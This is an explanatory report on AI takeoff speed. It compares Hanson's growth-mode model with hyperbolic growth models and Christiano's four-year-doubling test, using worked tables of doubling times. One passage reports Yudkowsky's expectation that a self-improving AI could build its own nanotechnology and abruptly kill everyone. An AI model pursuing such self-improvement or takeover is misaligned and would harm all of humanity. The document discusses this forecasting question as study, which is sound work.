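# Takeoff speed: one sudden transition or a series of accelerations

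## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the economy or far exceeding humans. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly that period passes. The subject involves economic history as well as computer science, because world economic growth has sped up at least twice, first with farming and then with industry, and many forecasters expect advanced AI to speed it up again.

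People disagree about how economic growth would accelerate. It might jump once, from today's pace to an enormously faster one. It might instead rise in separate *stages*, each with its own main cause and typical growth rate. For example, machines that think might drive one stage, and machines that build other machines might drive another some years later. Or growth might speed up steadily, with no distinct step that anyone could identify afterwards. The difference matters in practice because a government that sees the economy begin to double every two years has a warning before it begins to double every month, which a single jump would not provide.

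### Growth, doubling times and acceleration

Most of the argument concerns *gross world product*, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double, which at a steady growth rate g is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Growth of 3.5% a year means a doubling about every 20 years, 19% means one every four years, and 41% means one every two. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year, and percentages are not much use at speeds like that.

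In this report, *acceleration* means that the growth rate rises, so that doubling times shrink. An economy with a constant doubling time grows exponentially, adding more each year than the year before, but it is not accelerating in this sense. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on the blog of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the next 600, followed by 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, which brings the list to 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. The early figures are rough estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

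The post's title refers to one way to read such a list, as *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the thing that grows, so each doubling is quicker than the last. The economist Robin Hanson instead divides the long record into a few *growth modes*, which are long eras of roughly constant exponential growth separated by quick changes of pace.

### Three things that people call sudden

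A *discontinuity* is a sudden jump in the level of some ability or output, far ahead of its earlier trend. World output would go through one if it were $100 trillion a year one evening and $200 trillion the next morning. A *growth-rate jump* is a sudden change in how fast the level grows. Output the next morning would be almost the same as the evening before, but it would now double every month instead of every 20 years. Growth can also be fast and continuous throughout, with the rate rising in small, closely spaced steps that are all over within a few years.

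None of this determines how long a takeoff lasts, and some writers classify takeoffs by duration alone. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. On that scale, a smooth three-year climb and a jump followed by three years of very fast growth would both be moderate.

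### Minds first, then bodies

The idea that one acceleration might follow another came up in June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson then shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson had just published an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in which he used the timing and size of past accelerations to forecast another, after which the economy would double every few weeks. He thought a kind of AI could plausibly cause it. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June and Hanson replied the same day. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both posts.

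Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to extrapolate from economic history. He argued that natural selection and human brains had produced better and better designs but, with rare exceptions such as sex and science, had not improved themselves. An AI that could redesign itself would break that pattern. If it also thought millions of times faster than people and had molecular nanotechnology, he saw no reason for it to keep to one-month doublings. A milder invention, such as drugs that each added five IQ points, might bring the doubling time only to about seven years. He could not see how a single forecast could cover both the AI and the drugs.

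Hanson replied that his forecast was unconditional, an estimate for the next big innovation whatever it turned out to be. He also tested Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. If new kinds of optimiser matter most, he argued, the arrival of humans should have raised the growth rate far more than farming or industry did, but he saw three increases of similar size. He pointed out that the two forecasts did not yet conflict, since neither man had claimed that fully general AI would be the next big innovation. In *The Conversation So Far* (2008), a tongue-in-cheek paraphrase of the exchange, Hanson asks why Yudkowsky's singularity (their word for such an acceleration) couldn't come after his own.

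A commenter on that post suggested one possible sequence of this kind. Synthetic minds would come first and synthetic bodies second, because advanced AI would help produce advanced nanotechnology. Each shift would happen when the engineered technology became broadly competitive with the natural one it was replacing.

The reader's guess was only a few lines long and left out how large each shift would be and how far apart they would fall. Its trigger, machines becoming competitive with brains, is also open to doubt. Machines reach that point at one task after another (they passed us at arithmetic long ago), so even a real threshold could be spread over many years and look gradual. Later writers have kept the reader's order. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts abundant AI labour first and self-replicating robots second, and tentatively estimates that with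 present physical technology such robots might double in number in about a year.

A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips. An *industrial explosion* is accelerating growth in physical production that begins once machines can build more machines without human labour.

At Hanson's forecast pace of 2.3 weeks per doubling, 16 doublings would multiply output by 65,536 in 36.8 weeks, which the reader noted in the comments is shorter than a pregnancy. The reader thought physical limits made 52 further doublings unlikely. Those doublings would make the economy about 4.5 quadrillion times larger in 2.3 years.

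Both figures bear on whether anyone would see two stages. Growth at that pace would reach physical limits very quickly. If machine minds alone brought on 2.3-week doublings, machine bodies would have to arrive within months to count as a separate acceleration. Two stages would be clearly visible only if the first were much slower.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning produced AI well ahead of uploading. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano then took over the gradualist side of the argument. In an essay of 24 February 2018, he stated the gradual view so that economic statistics could confirm or refute it. He defined a slow takeoff as one with "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year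 interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over the essay in writing. One passage Yudkowsky picked out describes the opposing view as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. The doubling time would fall from 23 years to about ten weeks without pausing at 2.6 years. Christiano expected a period of intermediate growth between the two.

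*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Christiano's word "slow" suggests a long wait, when he meant a smooth curve. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, says that a "slow" takeoff is in a sense necessarily faster, because on a graph its curve lies above the "fast" one at every point. That is true if both curves reach superhuman AI on the same date, but Yudkowsky denies that they would. In his drawing, the gradual curve starts to rise a little before the sharp one peaks, and reaches the top later.

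AI Impacts takes "before" to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, almost any growing economy would qualify, because a year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which output at least doubles.

### Three paths

Suppose an economy has been doubling every 20 years. On path A, it switches straight to doubling every month. On path B, it doubles every two years for six years, then switches to doubling every month. On path C, each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, so the first takes 20 years, the next 14, then 9.8, 6.9, 4.8 and so on. The table assumes steady growth between changes of pace.

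| Path | First four-year doubling ends | First one-year doubling begins | Slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 years, then 1 month | 24 days after the switch | 11 months before the switch | No |
| B: 20 years, then 2 years, then 1 month | 1.8 years after the first switch | 5 years after the first switch | Yes |
| C: each doubling takes 70% of the time of the last | Year 57 | Year 63 | Yes |

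In the entry for path A, the one-year doubling begins before anything has changed, because a year of eleven slow months and one fast month already contains a doubling.

No path has a discontinuity in level. Even on path A, output rises by only 2.3% on the first day of the new pace, though that would be astonishing after growth of 3.5% a year. Paths A and B do contain growth-rate jumps. On path C the growth rate goes from 3.5% to 5.1% to 7.3%, and nobody living through the early decades would notice anything abrupt. Path C cannot continue for ever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into 67 years. The physical limits that the reader raised in 2008 must stop it somewhere.

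The four-year test separates A from B (the staircase) and C (the ramp), but it does not separate B from C. The eight-year version separates them, because C passes it and B fails. B fails because its step from 20-year to two-year doublings is itself abrupt. B passes the four-year test only if its middle stage lasts long enough. If the two-year doublings go on for less than about two years and nine months, the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished, and the two-stage takeoff fails the test just as a single jump does.

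Past growth has mostly passed this test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times as many, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the evidence for that period is thin. The Industrial Revolution is not one of the two cases. In Christiano's series of doublings, the steepest drop in doubling time is from 600 years to 200, a factor of three, and the test allows a factor of four. A jump like path A's would have no precedent in the last 5,000 years, which is some evidence against it, but not much, because the whole record contains so few accelerations.

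### Output and ability

Gross world product can also be a misleading measure of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. AI might improve gradually for years while its share of the economy stayed too small to affect the total. By the time its effect showed up in the statistics, AI would be close to transforming everything, and the four-year doubling would never happen.

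A calculation in the discussion of that post shows that whether this happens depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1% of human output, so the total has already roughly doubled, and ordinary growth in human output completes the four-year doubling. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling has come first, even though AI output has grown at a constant rate throughout.

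Yudkowsky expects the test to fail for a different reason. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of 3,000% growth. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold world output close to its trend, and that an AI that built its own nanotechnology could leave the trend without anything to pull it back. He was not impressed by the reply that a slightly weaker AI would have come first, noting that an almost critical nuclear pile preceded the first critical one by about an hour.

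In a November 2008 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, he had said that he cared about how fast good designs accumulate and was not trying to measure production. He thought knowledge turns into visible power only at the end of a long chain of causes. If he is right about that chain, years of steady economic growth are compatible with almost any trend in AI ability, including a sudden jump. Whether ability is likely to jump is a separate dispute that economic statistics cannot settle.

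## The growth-mode model: history as a series of steps

The growth rate has risen before, and Hanson bases his forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks on those earlier increases. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes two million years of economic history as three eras, each with its own steady doubling time, and works out what a fourth would look like if it resembled the others. The numbers below are from the revised version of 3 May 2000, and another revision followed that October.

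### Fifty-four estimates

Most of Hanson's 54 estimates of world product come from the economist Brad De Long. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, multiplied population by income per head. His income figures went back only to 1820, so he inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per head, and De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. His figures for world product before 1820 therefore depend on population estimates for both the number of people and their incomes.

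Hanson kept this series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, he replaced the single forty-year-old source De Long had used with two newer figures: about 10,000 people in two million BC, from genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

He began with the simplest version of the model, a sum of exponentials that each grow at their own constant rate. A fast-growing term starts out negligible, overtakes the slower ones, and then accounts for most of the total's growth. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbolic curve, the main alternative. The comparison favoured the exponentials, though, because four of them have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

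The four terms had doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The 58-year term became dominant in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903, so on this fit the Industrial Revolution consisted of two accelerations, 173 years apart. Hanson did not believe in the 58-year mode. He found it hard to interpret, and thought it appeared only because a plain sum cannot describe a transition as slow as the real one.

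### Making the steps sharp or gradual

To get rid of the extra term, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists call a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) combination:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the part of the economy that grows at the old rate, y is the part that grows at the new rate, and the power a controls how abruptly one gives way to the other. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. When a is very large, C is whichever of x and y is bigger, so growth switches to the new rate at once. Powers between 0 and 1 describe modes that complement each other and give a slower transition. The best fit with three modes and two powers was as follows.

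| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product | Power a of the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The growth mode before hunting is the growth of animal brains. The largest brain on Earth doubled in size about every 34 million years, some 16 times in all. Hanson used this as an extra comparison, but admitted that brain size is not obviously a kind of economic product.

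The average error was 1.7%, and the total squared error was 8.5% smaller than that of the four-term sum, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Hanson preferred this version and thought the two powers made historical sense. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting fairly sharply. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology improved farms.

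### How long a transition takes

The formula also gives the length of a transition in years. Suppose x grows at a continuous rate g₁ and y at a continuous rate g₂ (the continuous rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time). Differentiating ln C shows that the whole economy grows at a weighted average of the two rates:

growth rate of C = (1 − w)g₁ + w·g₂, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight w starts near 0 and ends near 1. If t₀ is the date at which x and y are equal, then ln(w/(1 − w)) = a(g₂ − g₁)(t − t₀), so w follows an S-shaped curve. As w goes from 10% to 90%, the left-hand side rises by 2 ln 9, or about 4.39, which takes about 4.39/(a(g₂ − g₁)) years.

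| Transition | Power a | g₂ − g₁, per year | Time for w to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 2.4 | 0.00076 | about 2,400 years |
| Farming to industry | 0.094 | 0.109 | about 430 years |
| Industry to a mode doubling every 2.3 weeks | 0.094 | 15.6 | about 3 years |
| The same, with farming's power | 2.4 | 15.6 | about 6 weeks |

The transition to farming has a sharper power than the transition to industry, but it took much longer in calendar time because farming's growth rate was so low. It was sharp relative to the hunting economy, since its 2,400 years were only about 1% of that economy's doubling time. The transition to industry took 430 years, nearly half of farming's doubling time.

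The midpoint of those 430 years is 2020, so the weight of the industrial mode reaches 10% in 1806 and 90% in 2234. A transition this long is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration. On Hanson's preferred fit, growth has sped up continuously for the last two centuries, and the transition is only about halfway complete. AI Impacts likewise found that the Industrial Revolution was not abrupt by the four-to-one test.

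The date also puzzled the programmer Hal Finney, an early reader, who told Hanson that he first took it for a typing error (it was 2019 in the draft Finney saw). Their exchange is preserved in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000). In the paper, Hanson accepts that the date makes sense only if much of today's non-farming economy still belongs to the old mode. The algebra suggests that x and y are not sectors. When they are equal, C is 2^(1/a) times as large as either one, which for a power of 0.094 is about 1,600 times. Almost all of the output in the model comes from the way the two parts combine, and statisticians could not find either part in the national accounts.

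### The forecast of a next mode

For his forecast, Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble one of the earlier ones. If it sped up growth by one of the three factors in his table, the economy would then double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

The precision depends on the choice of formula. The four-term sum fitted the data almost as well, and applying the same reasoning to it gives new doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The shortest is under three weeks, and the longest corresponds to growth of 19% a year.

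The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming had, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as the brain mode, it would end in 2072. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

Hanson's forecast changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list announcement of an early version, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, within about fifty years. In the abstract of the later version, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. By 2004, he forecast a doubling time of 7 to 16 days within about seventy years, in an essay that Finney (2004) forwarded to another mailing list as *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*.

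The best-known statement of the model is Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. Hanson wrote that past transitions had raised the growth rate between 60- and 250-fold, and that a similar one would take the economy from doubling every 15 years to doubling every week to every month. The arithmetic does not quite work, because 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is three weeks. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. The factor of 60, however, comes from comparing farming's doubling time of 900 years with the observed 15.

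The 2004 essay describes a transition year by year, assuming it is as gradual as the industrial one. Growth is 6% in 2040 and changes by no more than a normal fluctuation in 2041. It then rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Even this gradual version is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test because, on these figures, output grows by only about 70%, rather than doubling, in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins around July 2044. A government would see about two years of unusual growth figures before that doubling began.

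Hanson did not expect a long series of such modes. Even if the next one doubled only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would be over in forty years. He could not say how many faster modes might follow, but thought it very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. By his own formula, growth might well hit a limit before even the next mode had settled into its new pace. With industry's power of 0.094, output doubles about 34 times while the new mode's weight climbs from 10% to 90%, which is more than a ten-billion-fold increase.

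### What could drive it

As Hanson interprets the model, a new mode is already present inside the old economy, too small to notice but growing at roughly its eventual rate. Most fast-growing things slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one reorganises the economy around itself. He suggested science as an example of something that had behaved this way before industry took over. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy took about a century to double.

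This gives a way to look for the next mode, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast of doublings every two weeks. Hanson's example of something growing fast in 2000 was computer hardware, which doubled every year or two. If the whole economy grew at that rate in the next mode, the acceleration would be very large, but much smaller than forecast. Hanson does mention formal models, including one of his own, in which the economy doubles in about a year, or much less, once computers replace most human labour.

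He settled on labour by ruling out the alternatives. In the 2008 article, he argued that wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so only a technology that replaced or greatly improved human workers could change total income that much. He thought even radical nanotechnology would not. Machine workers would also remove a limit on growth, because factories can make them far faster than people can raise and educate children.

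When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he pointed to a conflict with another of Hanson's papers, which had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies such as the computer, and that no single invention was likely to push it quickly into very high growth. The essay partly answers this, because machines that can do almost every job are not just another tool for human workers to learn. But the machines would still need buildings, power and materials, and the growth-mode model leaves out how fast those can expand.

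### Testing the fit on later data

Hanson tested his two formulas by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with the twentieth century. The four-term sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, and the CES formula predicted 22-fold growth. In De Long's series, it grew 37-fold. The CES formula fell short because it put industry's takeover around 2060, though it gave almost the same doubling time for the new mode, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

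The sum's prediction was impressively close, but Hanson had chosen four terms after seeing the whole series. Much of the 37-fold growth also comes from an assumption. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for this, he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income per head since then by four. Without the adjustment, his figures show 19-fold growth over the century. The adjustment also raises growth before 1900, so leaving it out would have lowered the predictions too.

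The years since 2000 are a fairer test, because Hanson fitted neither formula to them. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Extending De Long's allowance for new goods would raise that to about 2.3-fold. The four-term sum implies growth of about 2.4-fold over those years, which is again closer than the 2.7-fold or so implied by Hanson's CES fit.

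The direction of change is a bigger problem for the CES fit. It has the doubling time falling from nearly 18 years in 1961 to about 12.5 in 2020. Hanson himself later gave the average doubling time as 20 years since 1961 and 24 years since 1980, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Growth has slowed where the formula has it speeding up. (It also lags far behind a simple extrapolation of the long-run trend, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out, so the slowdown is awkward for more than one model.)

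All this weakens the case for doublings every two weeks in particular. The formula that produces that figure has a worse record outside its own data than the other formula, which allows for a next mode that doubles every year or every four years. Such an economy would look more like the middle stage of path B than the single jump of path A.

### Erdil's odds

The forecaster Ege Erdil asked how likely the present growth mode is to end soon. He assumed that the number of doublings in a mode follows an exponential distribution, so a mode that is still running has the same chance of ending during each doubling. The rate at which modes end is unknown, and he began with a standard prior that carries almost no information about it. His evidence was two finished modes, which lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and the present mode, which has already run for 10.

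Those numbers add up to 26.4 doublings, in which a mode has ended twice. The chance that ours ends within the next x doublings is then

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For two more doublings (x = 2), or about 40 years at one doubling every 20 years, the chance is 14%. For five, or about a century, it is 29%. The median is about 11 more doublings, or more than two centuries. Adding the brain mode as a third finished case barely changes these results, and the chance for two doublings falls to 13%.

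In 2008 Hanson looked at much the same counts and remarked that, if modes last for similar numbers of doublings, "we seem already overdue for another transition." Erdil's calculation shows that this conclusion is premature, because if modes vary a good deal in length, one that has outlasted the earlier two is partly evidence that modes can be long.

Erdil meant the 14% as a starting point, to be updated with what one knows about AI. Raising the probability of a transition within two doublings to 50% would take evidence about six times as likely to appear if the transition is coming as if it isn't. When Erdil wrote, some years ago, he thought AI progress fell far short of that. He did think AI was the most likely cause, with a 65% chance of being responsible if a transition came within about a century. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a factor of six is not extreme.

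### Two transitions and a great deal of guesswork

Hanson's extrapolation rests on two economic transitions, or three if the growth of brains counts. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky finds no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern in timing or speed, but he calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess at what happens if they do. With only three speed-up factors, their striking similarity could easily be luck.

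They also depend on the weakest data. Erdil notes that the hunting era may have begun around 200,000 BC instead of two million BC. Its doubling time would then be about 22,000 years, and farming would have raised the growth rate only about 25-fold. A next transition of that size would cut a 6.3-year doubling time to about three months. De Long found that most long-run population series agree closely, but warned that this does not make them correct.

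Britain has better figures, and they do not show a clean step. One set of estimates puts growth there at about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and about 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. The first rate is already eight times the farming mode's rate, and the second is far below the 11.6% a year of Hanson's industrial mode. Erdil had defended the step model partly by arguing that industry reached different countries at different times, which would blur a sharp change in the world total and push the fitted date to 2020. That cannot explain why Britain, where industry started, also accelerated gradually. After a reader posted these figures in an online discussion, Erdil agreed that they favoured a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

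Roodman points out that, read literally, a sum of exponentials implies that industrial growth was already under way among our ancestors two million years ago but was too small to notice. At a doubling every 15 years, that allows for more than 130,000 doublings before 1903, so the industrial economy would have started out as a decimal fraction with some 40,000 zeros after the point. Hanson's paper contains a more sensible story, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The equation includes no such condition, so its good fit does not support that story in particular.

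### Hanson's later tests and replies

Hanson later compared the model with archaeology in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He assumes that the farming and industrial transitions were similarly smooth. If so, growth should have sped up gradually from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many archaeologists had believed instead in a burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago.

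He cites evidence against such a burst. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued that the roots of modern behaviour in Africa went back some 300,000 years. Newer work suggested that South African hunters put stone points on their spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and excavators in Jordan found a 20,000-year-old settlement full of artefacts typical of much later sites.

These findings are weak evidence for the growth-mode model, because any smooth account of history predicts them equally well. They are also hard to reconcile with the published fit, which has a sharp farming transition from about 6000 to 3700 BC. For that transition to last tens of thousands of years, farming would need a power close to industry's 0.094, which gives about 62,000 years. Hanson seems to have dropped the difference between the two powers without saying so, and with it the six-week version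 of the next transition. In the post, he expects the next transition to come within about a century and finish within five years of starting.

He has also tried to explain why growth should stay steady within a mode. *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* argues that two forces roughly cancel. People use up the easiest innovations first, which slows growth, while a richer world that knows more finds new ones more easily, which speeds it up. But he infers this balance from the steadiness of growth, which is itself open to question. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that American productivity rises by a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage, so its growth rate slowly falls. International data fit this pattern too. Productivity is only one part of total output, but if total output behaved this way, its growth rate would fall during each era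 until something raised it again.

Hanson now also thinks the sequence could stall. He thinks the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and he expects population to peak in about thirty years as fertility falls. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he estimates that the world will get less than sixty to ninety more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, followed by a pause that could last for centuries. He thinks reaching human-level AI before the pause will be hard. If cheap human-level AI comes first, machines can take the place of the missing people and growth can continue.

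## The hyperbolic model: history as one continuous acceleration

The hyperbolic model explains with a single process the same history that Hanson divides into separate growth modes, each with its own cause. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Growth therefore speeds up as population and output increase. In this model, the farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on a single rising curve.

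In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate doesn't depend on size. If two villages never meet and each grows by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year. If they start sharing ideas, both can grow faster, because each can use the other's inventions without taking them away.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

The simplest equation for this process is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy or the population, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. Growth is exponential when B is 0 and hyperbolic when B is above 0.

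Starting from size y₀, the solution is

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

The quantity in brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. It reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(sB), and at that moment y is infinite.

Doubling times give the same result with less algebra. Each time y doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. If B is 1, a 20-year doubling is followed by doublings of 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and all the later doublings together take 20 years. Path C in the first section, where each doubling took 70% as long as the one before, follows this equation with B at about 0.51.

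### Doomsday and the isolated societies

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the equation in *Science* in 1960. They fitted it to 2,000 years of world population estimates, found B close to 1, and predicted a "doomsday" of infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. With B at 1, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until that date. The equation therefore implies population growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 10% a year in 2016.

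The predicted date of doomsday has now passed, but the prediction had failed long before. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and population growth slowed to about 1% a year. Richer people were having fewer children, so greater wealth no longer led to faster population growth, as the loop required.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea its standard economic form in 1993. He assumed that for most of history population rose until income per person fell back to subsistence, so he could use population as a proxy for technology. Using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, before the slowdown, he put B at 1.22 in one version and 1.03 in another.

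He also tested the theory on societies that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these populations should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population. Eurasia and Africa came first, Tasmania was near the bottom, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

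The test doesn't rely on a curve fitted to world totals, but it has only five cases, and the larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Within Eurasia, population is a poor guide to where industry began. Erdil points out that it began in Britain and the Netherlands, not in China, India or even France.

### Roodman's random process

Kremer's statistics allowed for random errors, but not for the way a shock in one decade feeds into growth in the next. An epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that depends on it. Roodman built this into the equation, in a paper that he wrote in 2020 and released as a preprint in May 2026:

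dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth described above. In the second, δ is normally negative and represents decay, such as worn-out equipment or forgotten knowledge. The last term adds a small random push at every instant, with σ setting its strength. Roodman chose the exact form of this term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how much chance mattered in history.

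The random term also represents complications that a single equation leaves out. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all feed one another. In two runs, the starting stocks of everything except population differed by only about 0.3%. One economy sank into permanent poverty, while the other escaped poverty and grew explosively around 1800.

His main estimate uses gross world product from 10,000 BC, when he puts it at $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

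That last number shows how little doubt the equation leaves if one accepts it, but there are good reasons not to. The predicted date varies a good deal with the data. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding nineteen more years of data made it sixteen years later. With De Long's figures up to 2000, the median was 2022.

The fitted equation matches history well in broad outline. When Roodman used it to simulate many histories starting in 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But when he used it to predict each observation from the previous one, the errors formed a pattern that independent shocks would be unlikely to produce. Output ranked progressively higher within the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has ranked steadily lower since 1960.

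The equation fits other data series worse. When Roodman applied it to income per person, the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC. When he fitted it to a million years of world output, the model implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. He suggests that language, which he dates to 40,000 or 50,000 years ago, may have changed the process so much that earlier data belong to a different model. Splitting history this way is a large exception to the theory, whose appeal is that it needs no separate eras.

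### What the infinity means

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation is being used outside the range where it works, and he names three things it omits.

The hyperbolic equation leaves out three things. It has no delays, treating every gain as instantly reinvested and spread through the whole economy, which is a tolerable approximation when growth is 1% a year but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. It also leaves out people's choices about how much to consume and invest, which would change as growth took off. Finally, it leaves out nature, although energy from the sun and the Earth's interior limits what an economy on Earth can produce.

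To show how nature could change the outcome, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself and that production uses up. The renewal brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output began to soar, the resources ran out and output fell to zero. Roodman hopes this collapse is unrealistic, partly because people would react. He concludes that a world in which everything feeds back on everything else is unstable, and could shoot upwards or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible candidate for an upward path.

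### The intermediate speeds

At B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If it followed the curve from there, the next doublings would go as follows.

| Doubling | Length | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13 years | 5.5% |
| 2nd | 8.9 years | 8% |
| 3rd | 6 years | 12% |
| 4th | 4.1 years | 18% |
| 5th | 2.8 years | 28% |
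| 6th | 1.9 years | 43% |

All the later doublings would fit into the following four years or so, and output would become infinite in 2060. Roodman's median date is 2047, thirteen years earlier, because his fitted curve overstates recent growth. Without random shocks, an explosion in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas the average since 2000 had been 3.7%.

On this curve, the first complete four-year doubling ends 8.6 years before the curve reaches infinity, and the first one-year doubling begins 3.2 years before it does. A government would have about five and a half years between the two. The curve therefore counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, as does any other hyperbolic curve with B below 2.

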